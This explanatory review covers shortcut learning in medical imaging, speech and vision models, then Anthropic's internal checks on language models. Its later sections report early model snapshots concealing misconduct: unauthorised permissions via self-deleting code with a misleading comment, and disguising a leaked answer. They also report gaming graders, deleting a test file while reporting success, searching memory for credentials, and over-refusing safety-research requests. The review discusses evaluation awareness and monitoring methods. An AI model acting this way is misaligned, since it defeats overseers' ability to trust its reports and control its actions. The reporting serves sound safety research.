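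They then trained simple classifiers on a summary of these activations. The fracture classifier had an AUC of 0.78. Another distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly, and a third predicted whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. Many of these properties were associated with fractures, since patients with different symptoms tend to go to different departments and scanners. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

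To test whether the fracture classifier depended on such associations, the researchers changed the test set by pairing each image showing a fracture with one without a fracture from a patient with similar recorded characteristics. The more characteristics they matched, the less recognising those characteristics could help the classifier.

| Test images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.78 |
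| Half with fractures, the rest chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched for scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than guessing, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. This is strong evidence that the classifier wasn't detecting fractures directly. The result doesn't show how much the scanner itself contributed, because the researchers matched all the hospital variables in one step. Matching for age and sex alone, a common precaution, would not have revealed the fault.

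The classifier was also weak. To compare many models quickly, the researchers shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and trained only the last step, and they had just 572 images with fractures to train on. A small fracture may not have been visible to the classifier, leaving it little to use except the associated variables.

A hip-fracture detector that Gale and colleagues developed in Australia passed the same kind of test. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched images. It located the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution, which removed the edges of the X-ray and kept the fine detail of the bone. Its training data also had more fractures and better labels, and fewer patient and hospital variables were available for matching. Badgeley and colleagues could not tell which of these differences made the detector more reliable.

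Even a useful cue can cause problems when a doctor combines a model's output with other information. If the model has already used the patient's age, a doctor who also considers age counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the classifier's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both. The loss is small, but a doctor who didn't know what the classifier relied on couldn't correct for the double counting.

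When a model accurately predicts something an image should not reveal, its accuracy is a sign of a shortcut. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, although a knee has no known feature that would reveal either habit. Engineers could use a label like this as a control. If a model can predict it, the images contain information about the patients or their hospitals that a diagnostic model could also use as a shortcut.

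#### Silence in clinical speech recordings

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar cues in recordings that researchers use to develop speech tests for neurological and psychiatric conditions. They started from a result in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), where classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus. Removing the speech is like covering the lungs in an X-ray, which made no difference to some COVID-19 detectors in a study that Jouaiti and Ma cite.

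The researchers tested five other collections. They used a program to separate speech from silence, then trained classifiers on the full recordings, the silent parts and the first second of each recording. They also repeated the tests after filtering out background noise. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the classes and weighted by class size, for features from wav2vec 2.0, a network pre-trained on speech.

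| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only | Silence, noise filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a motor speech disorder | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

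UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the researchers used it to test whether a classifier could recognise the recording site. The classifier could do this from silence alone.

Jouaiti and Ma compared silence with full recordings for the four collections with a clinical label, using three sets of features. Without noise filtering, silence did at least as well in five of the twelve comparisons (three for TORGO and two for DAIC-WOZ), but in none for the two Parkinson's collections. With filtering, it did at least as well in three (two for DAIC-WOZ and one for MDVR-KCL). These results are more mixed than their conclusion that silence frequently did as well as full recordings, or better, across all the collections.

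The five unfiltered results are also weaker than they look. Each test set held about a fifth of the speakers, which for TORGO means only three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The classifiers did not do much better, scoring between 0.66 and 0.75 on the unfiltered full recordings. They did as well on silence as on speech in this collection partly because they learned little from either.

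NeuroVoz may be stronger evidence of a recording cue. Its developers report recording everyone with the same equipment in the same surroundings, but the silent parts still gave scores of 0.65 to 0.71. With noise filtering, the scores fell to 0.48 to 0.62. However, silence can also contain real signs of illness, because breathing may differ between patients and healthy speakers, and a speech detector may classify a very quiet voice as silence.

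For TORGO, the researchers also looked for the cue itself by calculating Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. Loudness mattered most. It depends on the speaker, but also on the microphone's settings and distance from the mouth. After the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same volume, the F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for full recordings before, and the classifier relied on other features, including some that describe the voice. Since removing the loudness cue did not lower the score, the original score may not have depended on it.

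### Objects and people that appear with the target

Kauffmann and colleagues tested CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins on images of trucks and fish, using cues that are part of the scene. Garbage trucks often have a company's name on them, and photographs of a catch often include the person holding it. They used BiLRP to examine pairs of images from the same class. For two garbage trucks, CLIP's measure of similarity depended partly on a logo in the lower left corner of both pictures, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the trucks themselves. For fish, all three models responded to people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP responded especially to faces.

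The researchers attribute these differences to how each model was trained. Visible text or a recognisable face often helped CLIP match a picture to its caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned to match altered crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle of the picture tends to appear in both crops, so the model can solve the task without representing the fish.

They conclude that the faults come more from the training method than from the data. Comparing SimCLR with CLIP is not a clean test of this, because CLIP also learned from different data, a large collection of captioned internet images. The cropping explanation is more specific, and engineers could test it by training the same model on the same photographs with different crops.

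In the fish results, the models may have lost some accuracy on the images with people because these images were harder to classify. An ordinary supervised network also lost 2.0 percentage points on them, and CLIP lost 2.7. BarlowTwins lost 7.5 points, much more than the supervised network, but SimCLR (3.6 points) and CLIP lost only slightly more.

Removing CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps restored the accuracy lost to the inserted logos, and the researchers argue for making such repairs in the general model. Developers who correct only their own classifier have to repeat the work for every new task, and the next developer to use the general model may not know about the fault. But such a repair can harm other tasks, such as reading road signs or product labels, and the truck test could not reveal that harm. The preprint gives scores before and after the repair for CLIP but not for PubMedCLIP,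 where the same cue affected a diagnosis.

### Artefacts of preprocessing

Software usually resizes, crops or cleans data before a model receives it, and these steps can create a cue that was not in the original. In the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, one such cue was the blue padding around aeroplane photographs. When the researchers filled the borders differently, the network's output changed strongly.

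Another example is the defect detector that missed more defects after image resizing was improved. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated this change on MVTec-AD, a public benchmark with photographs of 15 kinds of product, rather than in a working factory. Their simple detector, D2Neighbors, adds up the squared pixel differences between a new image and images of defect-free products. They kept the five products on which its F1 score was above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

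Relevance maps showed that most of each anomaly score came from the defect itself and a smaller part from the background. A breakdown by frequency showed that the background's part came mostly from fine-grained noise. Without that noise, all the anomaly scores fell, and some defective products no longer triggered an alarm.

The detector's formula affects how much such noise matters. Suppose a defect changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, and noise changes 50,000 pixels by 0.01 each. If the detector adds up the plain differences, the defect contributes 50 and the noise 500. With squared differences, the defect contributes 25 and the noise 5. With fourth powers, the defect contributes 6.25 and the noise only 0.0005. The researchers tried all three versions. They also blurred the input to two detectors, which removed the fine-grained detail.

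| Detector | F1, old resizing | F1, new resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences, with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore, with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The version with plain differences had the highest score of the three before the change and the lowest after it. Blurring almost eliminated the drop in score and also improved the original scores. This is good evidence that the noise caused the failures. On other products, however, blurring could hide very fine defects, such as hairline cracks.

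An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared the pixels that several detectors relied on with human markings of the defects. Every detector relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases. Combining the detectors reduced the problem, probably because each made different mistakes. Combining them would help less with a cue that all of them used, such as the noise that affected both D2Neighbors and PatchCore.

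#### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) provides less clear evidence. Skull-stripping software is commonly used to remove everything outside the brain from a scan. The researchers suspected that this left an artificial outline that networks could use to recognise Alzheimer's disease. They took 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans in the same data split.

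The researchers trained the same type of network on eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four with it removed. Each set of four had one greyscale version and three black-and-white versions made with different brightness thresholds. Converting the scans to black and white kept the shapes but removed most of the texture. They repeated the training up to 30 times per version, with different data splits and starting weights.

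| Version of the scans | Accuracy, skull left in | Accuracy, skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

When the skull was removed from the scans, the networks did almost as well on black-and-white versions as on grey ones, so they needed very little texture information. The relevance maps were also similar, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 between the grey version and the three black-and-white versions. The correlation with the maps from grey scans that included the skull was only 0.13. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the outline created by skull-stripping as a shortcut.

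The experiment gives stronger evidence that the networks used shape than that the shape was misleading. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline contains real evidence of the disease, and the researchers chose their thresholds to preserve signs of shrinkage. Skull-stripping might also have helped the networks by removing irrelevant parts of the image. The 78.0% accuracy on black-and-white scans with the skull left in is also hard to explain by skull-stripping alone. A more direct test would vary only how the software draws the edge of the brain in a given scan and check whether a trained network's diagnosis changes.

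People can also add cues when they prepare data by hand. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* cites a study of brain-tumour scans from a public dataset. Radiologists had chosen the slices for the dataset, and their choice may have given the models a clue to the diagnosis.

### Why published cases give no rate

These audits show that models with good scores can have serious faults, and that engineers can sometimes find those faults by examining the model. They don't show how common such faults are, because researchers are more likely to publish an audit that exposes a fault than one that finds nothing. Suppose auditors examined 100 models, found faults in 20, and published all 20 of those audits but only two of the others. Readers would see faults in 91% of the published audits, although only 20% of the models examined had them.

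The researchers also often had a reason to expect a fault in what they studied. DeGrave and colleagues chose a way of combining datasets that made confounding almost inevitable, and Kauffmann and colleagues looked closely at products on which a very simple detector did surprisingly well. Such cases are sensible places to look for faults, but they aren't a representative sample of models.

Some studies include models or data without the suspected fault, such as Gale and colleagues' detector and the deep network that did not need the horse tag. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports tests of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays, using networks that each detect one type of shortcut. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists. The other three collections, curated by medical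 professionals, showed no such differences.

A clean result applies only to the cues tested. One of the three curated collections, BIMCV, also supplied the positive Spanish images for DeGrave and colleagues, who combined them with negatives from a different Spanish collection. Detectors trained on this combination still failed on data from elsewhere. A collection can therefore pass a test for sharpness and contrast and still contribute to a shortcut when developers combine it with other data.

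Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found and reduced reliance on artefacts in models trained on four medical datasets. The models included newer Vision Transformers as well as older convolutional networks. The researchers had added some of the artefacts themselves, so the study doesn't show how often trained models rely on artefacts in practice.

To estimate how common such faults are, researchers would have to choose a sample of models before knowing anything about their faults, audit them all in the same way and publish every result. Even then, they would count only the faults the audit could detect. Nobody has a complete list of the cues used by the models in these case studies, so the number of faults the auditors missed is unknown.

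## Language-model developers' internal checks before release

A language model has no single correct label to predict, but it can still behave well for the wrong reason. Suppose developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and its activations represent the situation as a test. If that representation contributes to the refusals, the model might comply when a real user makes the same request. Researchers call this representation evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply the model is conscious. As with the hospital tag, more tests won't reveal the problem if they all contain the cue that they are tests.

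A misleading cue can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model on its abilities and testing, describes refusals of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Earlier Claude models refused around 60% of a set of these requests, and Opus 4.6 still refused 14%. Anthropic attributes the refusals to wording that is common in attempted misuse, such as justifying a request before anyone has questioned it. Internal features for harmful requests and manipulation were active on the legitimate requests too.

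Most of these checks take place during post-training, when developers turn a network that has learned to predict text into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save snapshots of the model during training and can record each snapshot's activations.

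### Measuring evaluation awareness

Sometimes a model writes that it may be in a test, which Anthropic calls verbalised awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners in April 2026, also reports a search for unverbalised awareness, which appears in the model's activations but not in its text.

The researchers used transcripts of automated audits, in which one language model simulates users and situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, they examined the activations just before each of the audited model's replies with an activation verbalizer, a copy of that model trained to describe a single activation in English. They found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of the replies and some form of it, mostly unverbalised, in 7.6%. The other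 9.4% were ambiguous. In one scenario, the audited model had instructions to slip undisclosed advertisements into cooking advice. Its replies never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer described the situation as an evaluation of integrity.

As a control, the researchers applied the method to 465 transcripts of employees using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%) showed evaluation awareness, so the verbalizer doesn't describe everything as a test. However, most of the control sessions involved less dramatic situations than the audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that real use with higher stakes might also produce more of these descriptions.

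The researchers also built a probe from two sets of prompts, one describing a situation as a test and the other not. Its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's, so the 7.6% figure depends heavily on the choice of instrument. The model behaved about as well in the scenarios that most often produced unverbalised awareness as in the others. This is mild evidence against a large effect of such awareness on behaviour, although the scenarios differed in other ways.

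Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, uses evaluation-awareness probes to compare audits with real Claude Code sessions. The most realistic audits were simulations derived from real sessions, and about 30% of them scored no higher on the probes than the median real session. The figure would be about 50% if the probes could not distinguish these simulations from real sessions. Audits that did not imitate Claude Code sessions activated the probes substantially more.

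Internal evidence can also reveal that a model recognises a published experiment. In a 2024 study, researchers gave a Claude model fictional instructions to serve the interests of a company called Jones Foods. An early snapshot of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to those instructions when a prompt merely had the same format. In Anthropic's test, the final version no longer did so, and someone who read only its replies would have concluded that the association had disappeared. However, the activation verbalizer's output (which Anthropic then called an activation oracle) still included Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the study appeared.

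### Suppressing the representation

To find out whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in Opus 4.6. The researchers recorded the activations *h* for a prompt that indicated a test and for a matching prompt that did not, then subtracted one from the other:

v = h(test) − h(no test).

The result is a direction in activation space, like a concept vector. They then ran the model while subtracting a multiple of *v* from the activations at every layer:

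h′ = h − 0.1 · c · v.

The constant *c* sets the scale so that a strength of 1, instead of 0.1, would match the average size of the middle layer's activations. In Opus 4.6, 0.1 was roughly the highest strength that rarely produced garbled or otherwise unusual output.

The researchers made four such vectors. Two came from a varied set of prompts describing evaluation or ordinary use, one from a pair of sentences contrasting a test with a conversation, and one from a pair contrasting fiction with reality. For controls, they used sentence pairs with unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

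Subtracting the test-conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits and reduced verbalised awareness. The rate rose above that of two earlier models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The model mainly became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from an application's developer. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

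Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, using three evaluation-related vectors each time.

| Model | Vectors with a clear effect | Largest increases in bad behaviour | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 | Helping with misuse, following harmful instructions | Three related vectors did little |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 3 | Helping with misuse | The researchers tested an early version |
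| Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | Helping with misuse, deception, omissions, unfaithful reasoning | The intervention also degraded the output |

The increase in misuse across all three models suggests that the tests somewhat overstate how reliably these models refuse harmful requests. But according to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, another explanation for the increase is that the model may recognise attempted misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. If it also does this with real users, suppressing the representation removes a useful safeguard, and the test results may still predict real behaviour.

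A vector also contains everything else that differs between the prompts used to make it. In Opus 4.6, the only vector with a large effect came from a single pair of sentences, one of which described a simulated conversation. The effect might come from the idea of simulation or from some other difference in wording. Two vectors built from larger sets of prompts had effects in the later models, which is reassuring, but those vectors represented monitoring and behaving differently when observed, as well as testing.

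#### Side effects of the intervention

The Opus 4.8 results are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic tested 200 scenarios, chosen to include more cases in which the model mentions being tested. At the same strength of 0.1, every vector measurably degraded the output. The control vectors also increased misaligned behaviour and reduced verbalised awareness, though mostly by less than the evaluation-related vectors did. Only the difference from the controls is therefore evidence about evaluation awareness. For example, if a score for misaligned behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.6 with an evaluation-related vector and to 1.3 with the controls, half of the increase could come simply from disturbing the network.

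In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model's written reasoning often included a problem that its final answer did not address or mention. Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness makes the model slightly more honest and thorough. But damage to the network could also cause this mismatch between reasoning and answers, so the conclusion is less certain than the finding about misuse.

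Results that show no effect can also be misleading, because the suppression may be incomplete. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 opportunities to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone, and the model almost never did so, whether or not its awareness of being tested was suppressed. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers applied the activation verbalizer to 50 sampled tokens (words or parts of words) from each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the resulting descriptions suggested an evaluation. Suppression substantially reduced the share of transcripts that showed awareness, but the share remained fairly high. The model might therefore have avoided blackmail partly because it still represented the situation as a test.

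The counting rule may also have inflated that rate. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned an evaluation on 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, about 64% of transcripts would contain at least one false mention. Judging the remaining awareness requires comparing that rate with the rate in transcripts of real use, counted under the same rule.

The researchers also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. While Opus 4.6 answered questions from two biology tests, they suppressed its evaluation awareness and, separately, representations associated with refusal. Accuracy did not change significantly. This is some evidence against sandbagging on those tests, although enough of the suppressed representations may have remained to affect the model's answers.

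### Behaviour that the text did not explain

During the post-training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored sparse autoencoder features that corresponded to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A program built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting cases, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

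With this threshold, each feature flags about one in a hundred transcripts even if all the transcripts resemble the comparison set. The number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves, but reviewers can use the flags to find problems. In one case, a bug in a training scenario left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied the files instead. The result was acceptable, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model planned this workaround. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

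The text and activations differed most clearly in two cases where early versions of the model tried to hide misconduct. In the first, the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have by inserting code into a configuration file. It made the code delete itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. While it ran the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described an effort to avoid detection. The comment's explanation was technically plausible, so the text alone would have left more doubt about the model's intent.

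In the second case, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While it was debugging another problem, an overly broad search displayed the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked value with a widened margin of error, and wrote in its reasoning that the margin should not look implausibly narrow. The concealment was already clear from this text, so the internal evidence helped mainly by suggesting that the model had found the answer by accident. Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final model.

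Researchers found another kind of wrong reason in training transcripts, where the model's activations represented a grader that the model did not mention. In one task, the model was told not to use macros (small automated scripts), but it used them and added an unused variable declaring that it hadn't. The verbalizer's output described the variable as a trick to mislead a checker. In another task, the model broke a working software test, deleted the test file despite instructions not to modify such files, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens.

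In the second case, the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to contain one, and trusts the verbalizer because its descriptions mentioned grading so many times. But the verbalizer could have made the same error each time. Anthropic did not test whether the representation of a grader changed what the model did.

Anthropic extended the search to tens of thousands of training episodes for Opus 4.8, sampling 50 tokens from each. About 5% of episodes showed signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Across all episodes, including those where the prompt did mention grading, a language model classified 0.5% as cases of Opus 4.8 adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not trust the exact rates. The rates are also averages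 over the training run, so those for the finished model may differ.

For Opus 4.8, the researchers also started from suspicious behaviour. They gave a Claude-based investigator transcripts of it, along with tools for examining the activations, and asked it to look for conflicts between the activations and the model's stated reasoning. In one case, a user asked for a description of an image but had not attached one, and the model invented a description. Its written reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, although a feature for missing attachments was active. This makes it less likely that the model simply failed to detect the missing image, but it doesn't show why the model invented a description.

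#### When the label suggests the wrong cause

A feature's label can also mislead an investigator. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of external tools. In one example, the correct answer to a calculation was 491 and a tool returned 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so researchers suspected intentional dishonesty.

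They then built an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output. The graph indicated that the model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's answer. The deception features activated after the model had written 491, when the discrepancy was already in the text, so they helped show how the model represented its answer but not why it had produced it.

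Even a successful intervention can be hard to interpret. While trying to complete a programming task, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and continued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model then refused the task as unsafe. Researchers could have mistaken the feature for a pure safeguard if they had only strengthened it, or for a pure cause of the misconduct if they had only weakened it.

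In the same investigation, researchers cut transcripts of real programming sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue while they altered its activations. To their surprise, vectors for calm and relaxation made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. With the negative vectors, the model deliberated more before acting. Destructive actions also tended to follow higher activation of positive emotion vectors when the researchers did not intervene. The two results support each other, although both come from an early version of the model in which such actions were more common.

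### Comparing stages of training

Developers can also look for faults by comparing a model's internals at different stages of training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran several post-training snapshots on the same kinds of material, listed the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity increased or decreased most, and inspected those features by hand. The autoencoder was trained on a single snapshot, so researchers first checked that it could reconstruct other snapshots' activations about equally well.

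Many of the changes matched the purpose of the training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tasks. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy, in which a simulated user often makes unsupported claims that the model may agree with. Features for AI characters in science fiction became less active on prompts that tested for sabotage or blackmail, which suggests that the model associated these scenarios less with fiction. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of evaluation, and Anthropic does not explain why.

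The researchers found nothing particularly concerning. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. The comparison is useful because a model's safety scores can improve during training while the model also gets better at recognizing the tests.

Researchers still need a causal test to tell whether a change in a feature explains a change in behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had the original pretrained model and the final model continue the same transcripts from just before various kinds of misconduct. The final model cheated on tasks and took excessive initiative more often, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or act destructively. The researchers tried to explain these differences through individual features and largely failed. Features often affected behaviour differently at different stages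 of training, and changes in their activity did not clearly correspond to those effects.

In some cases, searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour was much simpler and worked better. The researchers found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour. An internal comparison can narrow the search for a fault, but the evidence engineers need to correct it may be in the training data.

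### Answer thrashing

A fault in the training data also explains an error Opus 4.6 made during training. While calculating the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly derived the correct answer, 24 square centimetres, but wrote 48 each time it tried to state the result. It noticed the error, corrected it and made it again, at one point suggesting that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer was 48.

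Anthropic calls this behavior "answer thrashing." It often occurred on problems where the label used to assign rewards was wrong. In the triangle problem, training had rewarded the model for answering 48, so the answer it had learned conflicted with the one it calculated.

The internal evidence supported this account. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model processed the problem. When applied to a word in the problem, the activation verbalizer also described 48 as the standard answer. The model had apparently memorised 48 as the answer and could recall it without calculating it. Anthropic did not see this distressed reasoning in ordinary trial use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

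The triangle example is useful because the same wrong label could have caused a less visible fault. A model that memorised 48 and wrote a convincing derivation for it would have received the same reward without showing any conflict, and its test score would have improved if the test used the same wrong label. The features that revealed the conflict are imperfect detectors. One for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, including many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress. Later, the monitoring system for Opus 4.8 used distress-related features to find more cases of answer thrashing.

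### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA's first network, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into English text, and its second network turns the text back into an activation. A sparse autoencoder instead produces features that someone must label later.

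Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, set out the training procedure before criticising what researchers infer from it. The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model under study. It receives an activation *h* in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a few short phrases about it. The reconstructor is a copy that ends at the layer from which *h* came. It reads the phrases and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training tries to minimise

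‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. Training doesn't require correct descriptions of the activations, which in most cases nobody knows.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both networks on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from those summaries. The summaries describe what the model has read, not what it has computed, and the researchers acknowledge that training on them may bias the verbalizer's descriptions.

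The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many examples. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of about 0.6 to 0.8. Each NLA covers only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so it can miss information in other layers.

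#### Tracing a fault to the training data

In the most useful debugging case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the activations represented the language well before the model wrote anything in it. In the Russian case, the verbalizer's output suggested that the message had been translated from Russian, and a sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia became active at about the same point.

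Šekrst and Geld recount that this led researchers to malformed fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The model could have learned from such pairs to answer certain English messages in another language. The descriptions were useful because they suggested a specific fault that researchers could confirm in the data.

Researchers can also use NLAs to intervene on a model's activations. When the model had to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. In an experiment with a planted flaw, an auditing agent with an NLA found the cause without access to the training data,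 which agents with earlier tools had failed to do.

#### Identification and explanation

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents the method as one that "does speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is true.

Suppose a verbalizer writes, "This prompt looks like a safety test, and the model is refusing because of it." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to approximate the activation, without the causal claim in the second half. Replacing that claim with "but the model would refuse anyway" might hardly change the score, although the implications for safety would be very different. Researchers could distinguish the two claims by suppressing the representation of a test and checking whether the model still refuses.

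Evidence from the NLA paper partly supports this criticism. The paper removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Removing true claims about the input text worsened it more than removing false ones, which is encouraging. But false claims on a related topic also helped more than unrelated ones, so a claim can improve the reconstruction by being close to the truth. The differences were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The experiment tested only claims about the text, which a reader can check, not claims about the model's reasoning.

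The NLA paper recommends looking for recurring themes, treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld consider this sound advice for ordinary behaviour but point out that the necessary check is often missing where it matters most. Researchers can check a description of a language error against the data, but they have no independent record of evaluation awareness, meaning whether the model represents a situation as a test.

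In indirect checks, the NLA measure changes in the expected direction when researchers make prompts more realistic or steer the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial wording would behave in the same way. Researchers could test whether the measure tracks evaluation awareness or wording by comparing its values on awkwardly worded requests from real users and on tests written in natural language. If it followed the wording, the measure would itself rely on a spurious cue.

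The objection applies most to the rates of grader awareness, which depend much more on the verbalizer than the other findings do. The tool-result finding is also supported by an attribution graph, and the language finding by the discovery of faulty training data. Anthropic has not yet shown that the representation of grader awareness changes behaviour, so the rates are a useful reason to investigate but weak evidence of how often a model acts for the wrong reason.

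### Internal evidence and release decisions

Anthropic trained the models, built most of the instruments, chose which transcripts to discuss and decided how to interpret them. Other Claude models sorted or graded much of the evidence and might share blind spots with the models under examination. The company published unflattering results, including flaws in its own interventions, but outside readers can't see the cases it left out. The code for NLAs is public, according to Neuronpedia (2026), a website for examining model internals, so other researchers can train their own. To reproduce Anthropic's findings, they would need access to the activations of the same Claude models.

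The reasons Anthropic gives for its release decisions mainly concern capabilities and overall risk. For Opus 4.6, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy chose the required protections after reviewing Anthropic's capability assessments. Benchmarks could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached one danger threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. The company therefore relied heavily on staff judgement, including a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do this.

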